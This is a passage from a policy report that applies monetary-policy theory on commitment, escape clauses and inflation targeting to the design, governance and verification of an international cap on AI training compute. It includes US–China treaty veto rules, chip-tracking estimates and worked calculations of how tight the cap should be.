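Uncertainty about growth matters most of the three. Epoch AI's 80% interval, from 2 to 50 times a year, implies an uncertainty of about 0.55 and a break-even of 11 months. The narrower interval published by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies an uncertainty of 0.14 and a break-even of about 3.5 years. If the trend were known and growth only fluctuated around it, the schedule would stay ahead for 2.8 years.

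Whether the reviewers' bias stays constant or builds up matters even more. Suppose the cap should fall to a third of its previous level each year, and the reviewers skip two reductions in every three without making them up later. Their bias then grows by 0.32 orders of magnitude a year, faster than the schedule's typical error grows, so they never become more accurate than the schedule. If they skip only one in three, they become more accurate after about 1.6 years. Requiring reviewers to recalculate the cap from the base year at every review would therefore do more good than looking for slightly less biased reviewers.

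The parties cannot simply correct for a known bias. If they halved whatever cap the reviewers proposed, the reviewers could propose one twice as high.

### How high should the ceiling be?

The same numbers can be used to calculate a ceiling on the reviewers' choice. Suppose the reviewers sensibly combine their own measurement with the original forecast, then add their bias of 0.3. The best ceiling equals the average correct level across all the cases where they would want to reach or exceed that ceiling. The table gives typical errors in orders of magnitude (own calculation, assuming normally distributed errors).

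| Years since the schedule began | Schedule alone | Reviewers without a ceiling | Reviewers with the best ceiling | Best ceiling, relative to the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.06 times |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | about 4 times |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | about 100 times |

After one year the reviewers know little more than was known when the schedule was written, so the ceiling should be almost level with the schedule. By the third year the schedule may be so wrong that a tight ceiling would do more harm than the bias.

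With a bias of 0.3, the ceiling hardly improves accuracy after the first year. It is more useful as insurance against a larger bias. If the bias were 0.6, unrestricted reviewers would have a typical error of 0.69 after two years, compared with 0.60 for the schedule. A ceiling at 1.5 times the scheduled level would reduce the reviewers' error to 0.55.

These figures suggest a schedule that covers about two years at a time. During that period reviewers could tighten the cap but not loosen it, and at the end the parties would adopt a new schedule based on the latest measurements (this report's own suggestion). The calculation treats a cap that is too loose as no worse than one that is too tight by the same amount. Anyone who fears a catastrophe more than lost progress would want a lower cap.

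### Overriding the experts at a price

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann proposed combining a strict central banker of the kind Rogoff described with a government that can overrule the banker, but only with some trouble to itself, such as a public row. In normal times, overruling the banker isn't worth the trouble. When a severe shock hits, the banker knows that it would be, and gives way just enough that the government never has to do it.

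*Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) gives two real examples. New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the British Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". The Treasury did not use this power in the 2008 financial crisis or the 2020 pandemic.

The price of overruling the official is hard to set for a compute cap. In the earlier invented example, overruling a strict official is worth $200 billion a year to the government if investors have bet on a looser cap, but only $40 billion if relaxing the cap turns out to do little harm. A price high enough to stop the government from giving in to investors would therefore also stop it from correcting a cap that is too strict (own calculation). Lohmann's arrangement works when the government gains more from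 overruling the official in a real emergency than from giving in to everyday temptation, and for compute the opposite may be true.

Mihov and Sibert doubt that the arrangement works well even for central banks. The government has to choose a banker with exactly the right preferences and set exactly the right penalty for overriding that banker. People will also disagree about what counts as extreme, so an opportunistic government can claim an emergency that doesn't exist.

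Their alternative is an independent committee whose members serve overlapping terms and publish their votes. Some members, the hawks, always vote for zero inflation. The others, the doves, are tempted to inflate, but a new dove may vote like a hawk to gain a reputation for toughness, which makes later surprise inflation more effective. In a large shock, that pretence is no longer worth keeping up. The committee therefore tends to keep inflation low in normal times and to respond in emergencies, without government interference. Under a wide range of assumptions, the committee does better than either a strict zero-inflation rule or a single dove with full discretion.

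A cap authority could easily copy the overlapping terms and published votes of monetary policy committees (my own suggestion). Outsiders could then judge its members by their votes, even while effective compute remained hard to measure. But members' reputations for strictness would work only if some of them really did favor a tight cap, and a government that wanted a loose one could avoid appointing such people.

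### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a policymaker leave a rule under conditions that the rule itself describes. Robert Flood and Peter Isard analysed the idea in *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989), using a central bank that follows a simple rule in normal times and uses discretion in extreme ones. The gold standard worked somewhat like this, as Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland later argued. Britain stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed at the old rate in 1821. People could accept the suspension as part of the rule because the war was plain to see and they expected the government to return to gold afterwards.

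It would be much harder for outsiders to tell that a compute cap has become too tight than to tell that a country is at war. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies such a case, in which an official knows how much spending is justified but prefers to spend more. The official may spend freely up to a limit or ask for an audit, which costs money but reveals how much spending is justified. If the audit shows a large enough need, the official receives the justified amount, which is less than the official would have chosen.

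This combination of a limit and an escape clause is the best possible rule if audits are cheap enough. It also stops officials with smaller needs from getting more money by pretending to have a large one. Auditing everybody is never best, however cheap audits become, because some requests are too modest to be worth checking. When audits cost more, it can be better to check only mid-sized requests and approve the largest without an audit, but the supervisor must then stick to decisions that look wasteful once the facts are known. If the supervisor cannot do that, the limit with an escape clause is the best rule that uses audits.

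The wording of the clause matters. Until 2010 Germany could exceed its borrowing limit to correct a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe almost any recession. The newer clause requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control. Parliament must approve its use and a plan to repay the money. The government invoked it during the pandemic and later moved €60 billion of unused borrowing rights to a climate fund. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer in November 2023.

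An escape clause for a compute cap could let reviewers exceed their ceiling if separate auditors confirmed that efficiency had grown more slowly than the schedule assumed (own suggestion). The auditors would need access to the laboratories to rule out hidden progress. As an equivalent to Germany's repayment plan, the reviewers could set an expiry date for each exception, after which the cap would return to the schedule unless the auditors confirmed the evidence again.

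Trade agreements use a similar arrangement. Members of the World Trade Organization may set any tariff below a negotiated maximum but must verify special circumstances before they exceed it (Beshkar and Bond, 2017, *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*).

### Should the limit apply to computation or capability?

A compute cap restricts how much computing power developers use, and a capability cap would restrict what their AI systems can do. In economists' terms, compute is an instrument and capability is a target. A central bank's instrument is the interest rate, and its target is inflation.

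*Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2018) compares limits on actions with limits on outcomes. In its model, an agent chooses an action, and the outcome depends on that action and on a shock. The agent knows something about the shock in advance but wants to go further than the supervisor would like. The supervisor can punish either actions or outcomes that exceed a limit, and punishment leaves them both worse off.

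If the agent can foresee the shock perfectly, a limit on outcomes is ideal. The agent adjusts the action to meet the limit exactly, and the supervisor never has to punish anyone. If the agent knows nothing about the shock, the supervisor ends up punishing bad luck under the same limit, and a limit on actions works better. The limit on outcomes becomes the better choice once the agent's knowledge passes some level between these extremes. That level is higher when the agent is more biased and lower when a harsher punishment is available. In the version published in 2022, Halac and Yared find the same pattern for central banks. Inflation targets work best for a bank that is well informed and has only a mild commitment problem.

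In AI, the agent is a developer, the action is the amount of FLOP used in a training run, and the outcome is the capability of the finished model (own mapping). Developers can plan their FLOP almost exactly but predict capability only roughly. Suppose a developer's forecasts of effective compute are typically off by 0.5 orders of magnitude. To keep the risk of an accidental breach at 5%, it would have to aim a factor of 6.6 below the capability limit. If the typical error were 0.1 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5 would be enough (own calculation). Capability limits will therefore become more practical if forecasts improve.

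The model also assumes that the supervisor can observe the outcome and that punishment after the fact is enough. Hidden capabilities and copied weights undermine these assumptions, which strengthens the case for limiting computation.

The best rule in the 2018 paper uses both kinds of limit. The supervisor never punishes actions below a lower limit and always punishes actions above an upper one. Between the two, it punishes the agent only if the outcome is also too high. For AI, the parties might allow any run below 10^23 FLOP and ban any run above 10^24. A developer could train between those figures if the finished model stayed below an agreed capability score (own illustration). Regulators would gain experience with capability tests in the middle band, and the upper limit would still apply if the tests did not work.

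### Inflation targeting

Dozens of central banks now have a binding goal but are free to choose how to meet it. Ben Bernanke and Frederic Mishkin called this "constrained discretion" in *Inflation Targeting* (1997). The government or the bank announces an inflation target, often 2%. As *Shifting Policy Strategy in Keynesianism* (2020) explains, the bank may consult a formula such as Taylor's but decides how to set interest rates. Athey and colleagues see their ceiling as one justification for such targets, which are often ranges.

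In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Kehoe recommends that the Federal Reserve similarly have to explain large misses to Congress in detail.

Inflation targets have a good record, but it is hard to interpret. *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan, 2005) compares seven rich countries that adopted targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Inflation fell further in the seven, but it had also started higher, and countries with high inflation tended to improve with or without a target. After allowing for this, the paper finds no clear benefit. The results for poorer countries are more favourable. *Inflation Targeting in Emerging Economies* (Carlos Eduardo Gonçalves and João Salles, 2008) covers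 36 of them and finds that inflation fell more and growth was steadier in those with targets. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a theoretical paper by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, calculates that a central bank unable to commit itself does much worse than one that keeps to an inflation target.

The hardest test came after the pandemic. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, nine points above the target, and the governor wrote one letter after another. By May 2024 inflation was back at 2%, and unemployment had risen by less than a percentage point. Lowering inflation in the early 1980s had raised unemployment far more. Falling energy prices caused much of the fall in inflation this time, but it also helped that most people had never expected high inflation to last. The success was incomplete, since inflation was close to 4% again in 2025.

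A compute agreement could copy the letters more easily than the target (own suggestion). Because effective compute has no published index like the one for consumer prices, the parties would have to put the binding limit on the cap itself. They could still require reviewers to publish their reasons for setting any cap at more than double or less than half the scheduled level. Evidence that would reveal a dangerous training method could go only to the auditors.

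## What changes when the promise is made between rival states?

An inflation target is a promise a country makes to its own citizens, whereas a worldwide compute cap would be a promise between rival states, with no parliament or court above them to enforce it. Each state would still be tempted to relax the cap once expensive data centres stood idle. It would also worry that a rival might secretly train a larger model while it complied.

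### Two different problems

Time inconsistency involves one actor at two dates, while the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, involves several actors at one date. Each actor does better by breaking an agreement whatever the others do, but if they all break it, they all end up worse off than if everyone had kept it.

Suppose states A and B have agreed on a cap. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, using invented numbers where higher is better.

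| | B keeps the cap | B exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A exceeds the cap | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B keeps the cap, A gets 4 by exceeding it and only 3 by keeping it. If B exceeds the cap, A gets 1 by exceeding it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore exceeds the cap in either case. B reasons the same way, so both exceed the cap and each gets 1, when each would have had 3 if both had kept it.

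Now suppose a constitutional rule could force all of A's future governments to keep the cap, which would completely solve A's time-inconsistency problem. B would no longer have to fear that A would also exceed the cap, so B would exceed it and get 4. A would get 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had without the rule, so a sensible government would refuse to adopt it (own example). A promise to keep the cap only as long as B does would work better, but A would need a way to see whether B is keeping it.

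Two states that detected and answered every breach would have solved the prisoner's dilemma, but they could still give in to time inconsistency. A few years later, with idle data centres on both sides, they could agree to relax the cap together without either having cheated the other.

Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma depends on what they think they would gain by cheating. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI built anywhere would threaten everyone, including the country that built it. A government that believed this might value exceeding the cap alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to keep the cap as long as it trusted its rival to do so, which game theorists call an assurance game. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump,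 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). For a government that sees AI as more of a contest, as he does, the 4 in the table is about right.

### Monetary promises between countries

From the 1870s to 1914, most large economies exchanged their currencies for gold at a fixed rate. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland, in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995), interpret this as a solution to time inconsistency, with an escape clause for wars, which Britain had invoked in 1797. The United States used the same clause when it suspended gold payments early in its Civil War and resumed them at the pre-war price in 1879. Lenders who expected a return to gold were more willing to finance the next war, so a government gained from keeping its promise even if its neighbours broke theirs, and the system needed no treaty.

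The gold standard worked much worse between the world wars. France returned to gold at about a fifth of the franc's pre-war value, and gold flowed in. Its share of the world's gold reserves rose from 7% in 1927 to 27% in 1932, according to Douglas Irwin's *Did France Cause the Great Depression?* (2010). A state could follow the rule and still harm others. France kept its promise to exchange francs for gold, but it hoarded so much gold that it pushed prices down elsewhere.

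The European exchange-rate mechanism required its members to keep their currencies within agreed bands. Britain joined in October 1990, at a central rate of 2.95 German marks to the pound. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, then kept interest rates high to control inflation after reunification. Britain was in recession but had to keep its own rates high too, or the pound would fall. On 16 September 1992, investors sold so many pounds that the Bank of England raised its rate from 10% to 12% and announced 15% for the next day. That evening, the government withdrew the pound from the mechanism.

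The central banks were formally required to support weak currencies without limit, but in 1978 the Bundesbank had obtained its government's assurance that it could stop if German price stability was at stake. The promise of stable prices that made it credible at home took priority, which weakened its commitment to its neighbours. Maurice Obstfeld argued in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1996) that investors' doubts can themselves make an exchange rate too expensive to defend. In the earlier invented example, the authority likewise relaxed the compute cap only because investors had expected it to.

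Argentina tried a stricter commitment. In April 1991 a law fixed its currency to the dollar and required the central bank to back the money it issued with foreign reserves, an arrangement known as a currency board. Inflation fell from more than 2,000% in 1990 to below 10% by the end of 1993. Many people borrowed in dollars because they trusted the promise. A devaluation would ruin them, which gave the government even more reason to keep the promise.

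In January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall. Argentine goods became more expensive there, and a recession that had begun in 1998 dragged on. Argentina's government restricted bank withdrawals in December 2001, defaulted on its debt, and abandoned the peso's fixed exchange rate in January 2002. The peso lost about 70% of its value within six months, and the economy shrank by 11% that year. Heavy government borrowing was also to blame, but Brazil had made the fixed rate harder to keep without breaking any promise of its own. A state that bound itself to a falling compute cap could suffer in the same way if a country outside the agreement trained ever larger models (own comparison).

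The European Central Bank (ECB) is the most successful of these arrangements. Only a unanimous treaty change could remove its independence, but the bank makes its ordinary decisions by majority vote. In September 2012 it approved a plan to buy government bonds over the objections of Bundesbank president Jens Weidmann. A single country therefore cannot block the bank's policy or weaken its legal position.

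The same governments have been much less strict about their borrowing. They promised to keep budget deficits below 3% of national income, but left their finance ministers to judge one another. In November 2003 the ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany, which had both broken the limit, and no country has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit. One reason for the difference is that euro countries gave up their own currencies, so none of them can run a separate monetary policy, whereas states under a compute cap would still have the chips they need to exceed it (own comparison).

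### When cooperation makes things worse

Kenneth Rogoff, who proposed appointing a strict central banker, also showed in *Can International Monetary Policy Cooperation Be Counterproductive?* (1985) that cooperation between governments can raise inflation. When a central bank creates surprise inflation alone, its currency falls and imports become more expensive, which discourages it from doing so. If two central banks inflate together, the exchange rate between them does not move and this restraint disappears. Workers and firms expect this and build more inflation into their contracts.

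In the earlier model of Barro and Gordon, with a = 1 and b = 4, a central bank with discretion chose inflation of 4. Suppose that each point of inflation above the other country's also adds 1 to the loss, because imports cost more. Each bank, acting alone, then chooses 4 − 1 = 3, and each country loses ½ × 3² = 4.5. If the banks decide jointly, they no longer count the extra cost of imports, so inflation returns to 4 and each country loses 8 (own calculation). Cooperation does harm here only because the banks cannot make binding promises to their own citizens.

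A state considering relaxing a compute cap alone must expect its rival to follow. If both relax it together, neither falls behind. A joint council could therefore make it easier for two governments with idle data centres to loosen the cap, while the rest of the world shared the risk (own argument). The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the council invite other countries to join its debates but gives them no vote.

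### Who can block a lower cap?

The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body, which employs the experts, and an Executive Council, which sets policy and the budget. The Council also appoints the Director-General who leads the technical body. At first, the Council's only members are the United States and China. It can act only by consensus, and if its members disagree, "the proposed changes are not adopted". Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

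Suppose efficiency has tripled in a year, and the Director-General wants to lower the cap from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Director-General can do so immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either state can restore the 10^24 cap by withholding approval until the thirty days run out, and it does not have to show that the old cap is still safe.

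The temporary cut would give governments time to talk. But a large data centre can train a model at the old limit within hours, so a developer would lose little by waiting out the thirty days. The draft doesn't forbid the Director-General from ordering the same cut again on day 31, but a state that had just refused it could use its veto (own analysis).

Dismissing the Director-General also requires consensus, so one friendly state can prevent it. But the term lasts four years and the Council can renew it once, so a Director-General who wanted a second term would need the support of both states, including whichever one preferred a loose cap. The ECB's president serves a single eight-year term, which removes this pressure. A cap authority could copy that rule (own suggestion).

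Scher and colleagues have good reasons for giving both states a veto. An agreement that lacked either country would achieve little, and neither is likely to join if others could outvote it. Scher and colleagues also want to keep the Council small so that it can act quickly. If every member had a veto and an independent 80% chance of approving a cut, a Council of two would pass it 64% of the time and a Council of five only 33% (own calculation).

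The veto still favours whatever cap is already in force. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), Fritz Scharpf described how policies that need unanimous approval from governments can survive long after they have stopped working well. A cap is especially exposed to this because it loosens every year the Council does nothing. The state that prefers the looser cap can also demand something in return for its consent, such as easier access to chips (own argument).

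### Changing the default

A preset decline could keep the same two members and vetoes, but the cap would fall unless both states agreed to stop it. The table compares the two arrangements if the states never agree on a change. The preset schedule cuts the cap each year to a third of the previous year's level. The last three rows give the effective compute of the largest legal run (own calculations).

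| After three years without agreement | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Preset decline |
|---|---|---|
| Cap (FLOP) | 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| What one state can block | A lower cap | A slower decline |
| If efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year | 3.9 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| If efficiency tripled each year | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| If efficiency grew tenfold a year | 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

Under the preset decline, the veto protects the promise, much as the EU treaties protect the ECB. But it can also block the correction of a cap that is too tight. This could happen if efficiency grew slowly, because a state with few large data centres might veto any loosening to hold back a rival that had many.

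The rival could leave the agreement, however. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, six months after giving notice. A schedule that was far too tight could drive a state to leave, and then there would be no cap at all. This is another reason to prefer the two-year schedules suggested in the previous section. If the states could not agree on the next schedule, the cap could keep falling at the old rate until they did (own suggestion).

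The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers another model. Its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on the list. They try to reach consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, provided it includes most of the rich countries and most of the developing countries present. A council of only the United States and China could not copy this, because any majority would need both countries to agree. To use this model, they would have to include other countries and accept that one of them could be outvoted.

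### Verification

Central banking needs no foreign inspectors, because statisticians publish inflation every month and shoppers notice it. Inspection became more important in Europe once governments made promises to each other about their budgets. In October 2009 a new Greek government revealed that the year's deficit would exceed 12% of national income, although the official forecast had been below 4%. The EU then gave its statistical office stronger powers to audit national figures.

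The payoff table shows how good verification of a compute cap would have to be. Suppose B has a probability p of discovering a breach in time to respond in kind. If A exceeds the cap, it gets 1 with probability p and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3p. Keeping to the cap gives A 3, so A complies if p is more than one third. If a secret lead were worth 10 instead of 4, p would have to be more than 78% (own calculation). Countries that see AI as decisive for their security would therefore need much better verification than those that see it as one industry among many.

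Under the draft, states would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s into declared facilities. They would also have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve it in writing. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries.

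The rule for inspecting a suspected secret site has a serious gap, because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A state must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the Council calls for such a "challenge inspection", but the Council can do so only by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Adopting that default would require a larger council or a rule that the suspected state cannot vote (own suggestion). Even then, states might hesitate to request a challenge inspection, since no member of the convention has ever done so.

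Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: controlling the use of known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They are hopeful about the first two, even under a much lower cap. If inspectors could not tell what a known site was doing, they could switch it off. New chips are easy to track because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. In the worst case, governments could halt chip production.

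Hidden chips are the hardest problem, and it gets worse as the cap falls. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings, although it searched public sources and looked only for large sites.

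If one chip in a thousand stayed hidden, that would be about 20,000 chips. Satellites could miss them if they were spread over twenty sites of 1,000 each. If they were as fast as H100s, each site could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days (own calculation). Scher and colleagues also expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, but they are optimistic that a combination of methods, including sales records, interviews and protection for whistleblowers, would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten add that states that tracked all new chips would have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not whether governments would accept the intrusion.

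With a falling cap, rivals must agree on how fast efficiency is growing as well as how many FLOP each of them uses. A state whose laboratories had secretly found a better training method would have reason to hide it, both to keep the cap higher and to get more out of every permitted FLOP. A formula based on published results would not account for the method, and reporting it could reveal it to the rival. A preset decline has the advantage of requiring no information about either side's methods (own argument).

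### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI but have not announced any limit on computation. Their officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports another dialogue in September 2026. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit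 produced no major breakthroughs, although some analysts thought the working-level contacts could help stop problems from escalating.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

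These steps avoid most of the difficulties of a compute cap. Both countries gain from an incident channel, and neither has to give up a model or a data centre. The military understanding requires more, but an outsider could hardly check whether a person had made a decision. Neither step tests whether the two governments would accept inspectors or a limit that hurt their own companies (own interpretation). They could still lead to a larger agreement, since Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency and adding restrictions later.

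Competition over chips continued alongside the talks. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, inspectors will have to watch a second supply chain and will no longer be able to track new chips only through a handful of companies outside China (own inference).

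## What changes when mistakes cannot be undone and the cap itself is costly?

In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank that keeps a promise of zero inflation gives up nothing on average, because surprise inflation cannot raise employment for long. But every year that a compute cap binds, developers cannot train better models, and people go without the medicines and cheaper services those models might have brought. Even MIRI, which wants one of the strictest caps, accepts that a threshold set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table".

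In the earlier example, with a = 1 and b = 4, discretion led to a loss of 8 and the rule to a loss of zero. Suppose that keeping the promise also added a loss of c in each period. The rule would then be better only if c were below 8 (own calculation). For a compute cap, nobody knows c or the harm that the cap would prevent, so Barro and Gordon's result cannot show that a cap is worth having. It supports the narrower conclusion that if the parties want a cap, they will lose less with one that investors believe in.

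The loss from the cap also grows over time. If efficiency triples each year and the cap keeps effective compute at its first-day level, the best legal model after five years has 1/243 of the effective compute that the original FLOP limit would by then have allowed (own calculation). MIRI's proposal reduces this loss a little, because people could keep using models trained before the agreement, including those above the cap, and the parties could agree on exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

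### The price of delay

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of advanced AI widely known, makes a case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. More than 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the world's population. If a superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year's delay benefits people now alive only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A five-year delay would easily meet this standard if researchers used it to halve a 20% risk, but not if they learned nothing (own calculations).

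Bostrom's own models, which also allow for safety progress and a better quality of life afterwards, suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan for many of the models' settings is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

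This reasoning counts only people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom wrote in a comment on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Still, the calculation shows that a cap has to improve safety to justify the delay.

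Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, raises a different objection, about when to regulate. HeVse uses the finance concept of a "real option", the right but not the obligation to make an investment later. A government that waits can still regulate when it knows more, but it gives up that flexibility if it acts now. Rinehart adds that the US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

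The argument works as long as waiting leaves the later choices open. For compute, waiting closes some of them, because a cap that starts later has to start lower to be as strict. A developer might also train a dangerous model in the meantime. Keeping options open is then a reason to cap early, since people can train a model later but cannot recall one that has spread (own argument). Rinehart thinks detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them, but detection is of little use if nobody can contain a risk once they find it, and MIRI warns that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain.

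### Mistakes that last

The inflation of the 1970s was a damaging mistake, but the Fed under Volcker could correct it, with measurable job losses. No similar sacrifice would bring back model weights that thousands of people had copied. A training method is just as hard to withdraw once published. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes this irreversibility in its model: people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how.

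The velocity of money can fall again, as it did in 1982, but algorithmic efficiency almost never falls. If a better training method leaks, the authority therefore has to lower the cap permanently (this report's own application).

A cap that is too tight is certain to cause losses, but it is easier to correct, because the authority can raise it the following year. Raising it does not restore what people lost in the meantime, though, and a veto could keep the cap too tight for decades. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that holding up progress forever would be "a different kind of tragedy". A cap that is too loose may do no harm, but if it does, the harm may never end.

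### Can a good reputation replace a law?

In Barro and Gordon's account of reputation, people believe the bank's promise as long as it kept the last one. If it breaks a promise, they spend one period expecting the high inflation that discretion produces, and then trust it again. The bank therefore weighs a gain now against a punishment in the next period, which it discounts by a factor q. With a = 1 and b = 4, the bank gains 8 by breaking a promise of zero inflation and loses 8q from the punishment. Since q is less than one, the bank breaks the promise, and people know it will.

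The bank can keep a less ambitious promise, because the gain from breaking it is smaller. The lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is

π = (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

With q = 0.9, this comes to about 0.2, far below the 4 that discretion produces. Barro and Gordon note that a chance of the game ending has the same effect as discounting the future more heavily, since a bank gains nothing from its reputation once the game ends. The table shows how quickly this chance weakens the promise (own calculation).

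| Chance each period that the game ends | Lowest inflation the bank can credibly promise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 4.0 |

If a lapse in a compute cap allows a training run that produces an AI nobody can control, the game ends and there is no next period in which to punish the authority. An authority that believed in this danger would hardly need to worry about its reputation, because the prospect of disaster would already deter it. Reputation has to restrain governments that doubt the danger. It would do little to restrain one that expected a lapse to win it a decisive lead, because such a government would not need anyone's trust afterwards. For a routine postponement with, say, a 1% chance of ending the game, the threat of losing trust would be almost as strong as if the game were sure to continue (own argument).

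A known end date causes a further problem. Nobody can punish a broken promise in the last period, so people expect the bank to break it. The bank then has nothing to lose by breaking its promise in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period until no promise is credible. This reasoning would also apply to a cap that expires on a fixed date, so the parties might do better to tie its end to progress in safety (own suggestion). Barro and Gordon mention work by other economists in which promises can remain credible despite a known end date if people are unsure what the policymaker wants.

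They also describe how a bank can build trust by keeping inflation unexpectedly low in quiet times. Doing so hurts, but the bank does it so that people will still trust it when it inflates in an emergency. A cap authority could build trust by making its first reductions on time, while little capacity is idle (own application).

### How much tighter should the cap be?

The earlier comparison of schedules and reviewers used squared losses, which penalise loose and tight caps equally. If a loose cap could do permanent harm, a lopsided loss fits better. Let x be how far effective compute exceeds the intended level, in orders of magnitude, and let

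loss = exp(αx) − αx − 1

The economist Hal Varian introduced this function in 1975 for assessing property values. The loss is zero when x is zero, soon grows exponentially as x rises above zero, and grows almost in a straight line as x falls below it. A larger α makes the loss more lopsided. With α = 4, a cap ten times too loose gives a loss of about 50, and one ten times too tight gives a loss of about 3.

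Suppose the authority aims for an average of m, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. The average of exp(αx) is then exp(αm + α²σ²/2), so the expected loss is

exp(αm + α²σ²/2) − αm − 1

The authority lowers m until a further change would make no difference:

α exp(αm + α²σ²/2) − α = 0, so m = −ασ²/2

With α = 4 and σ = 0.5, the best target is 0.5 orders of magnitude below the intended level, which makes the cap about three times tighter. This lowers the expected loss from 6.4 to 2. If efficiency triples each year, this margin equals about one year of progress. The table shows how many times tighter the cap should be for other values. A cap ten times too loose is about 2 times as bad as one ten times too tight when α is 1, 4 times when α is 2 and 16 times when α is 4 (own calculations).

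| Typical error (orders of magnitude) | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |

The margin depends on the square of the error. If better measurement cut σ from 0.5 to 0.25, the cap would need to be only 1.3 times tighter at α = 4. Developers who want a higher cap therefore stand to gain from letting inspectors measure efficiency accurately.

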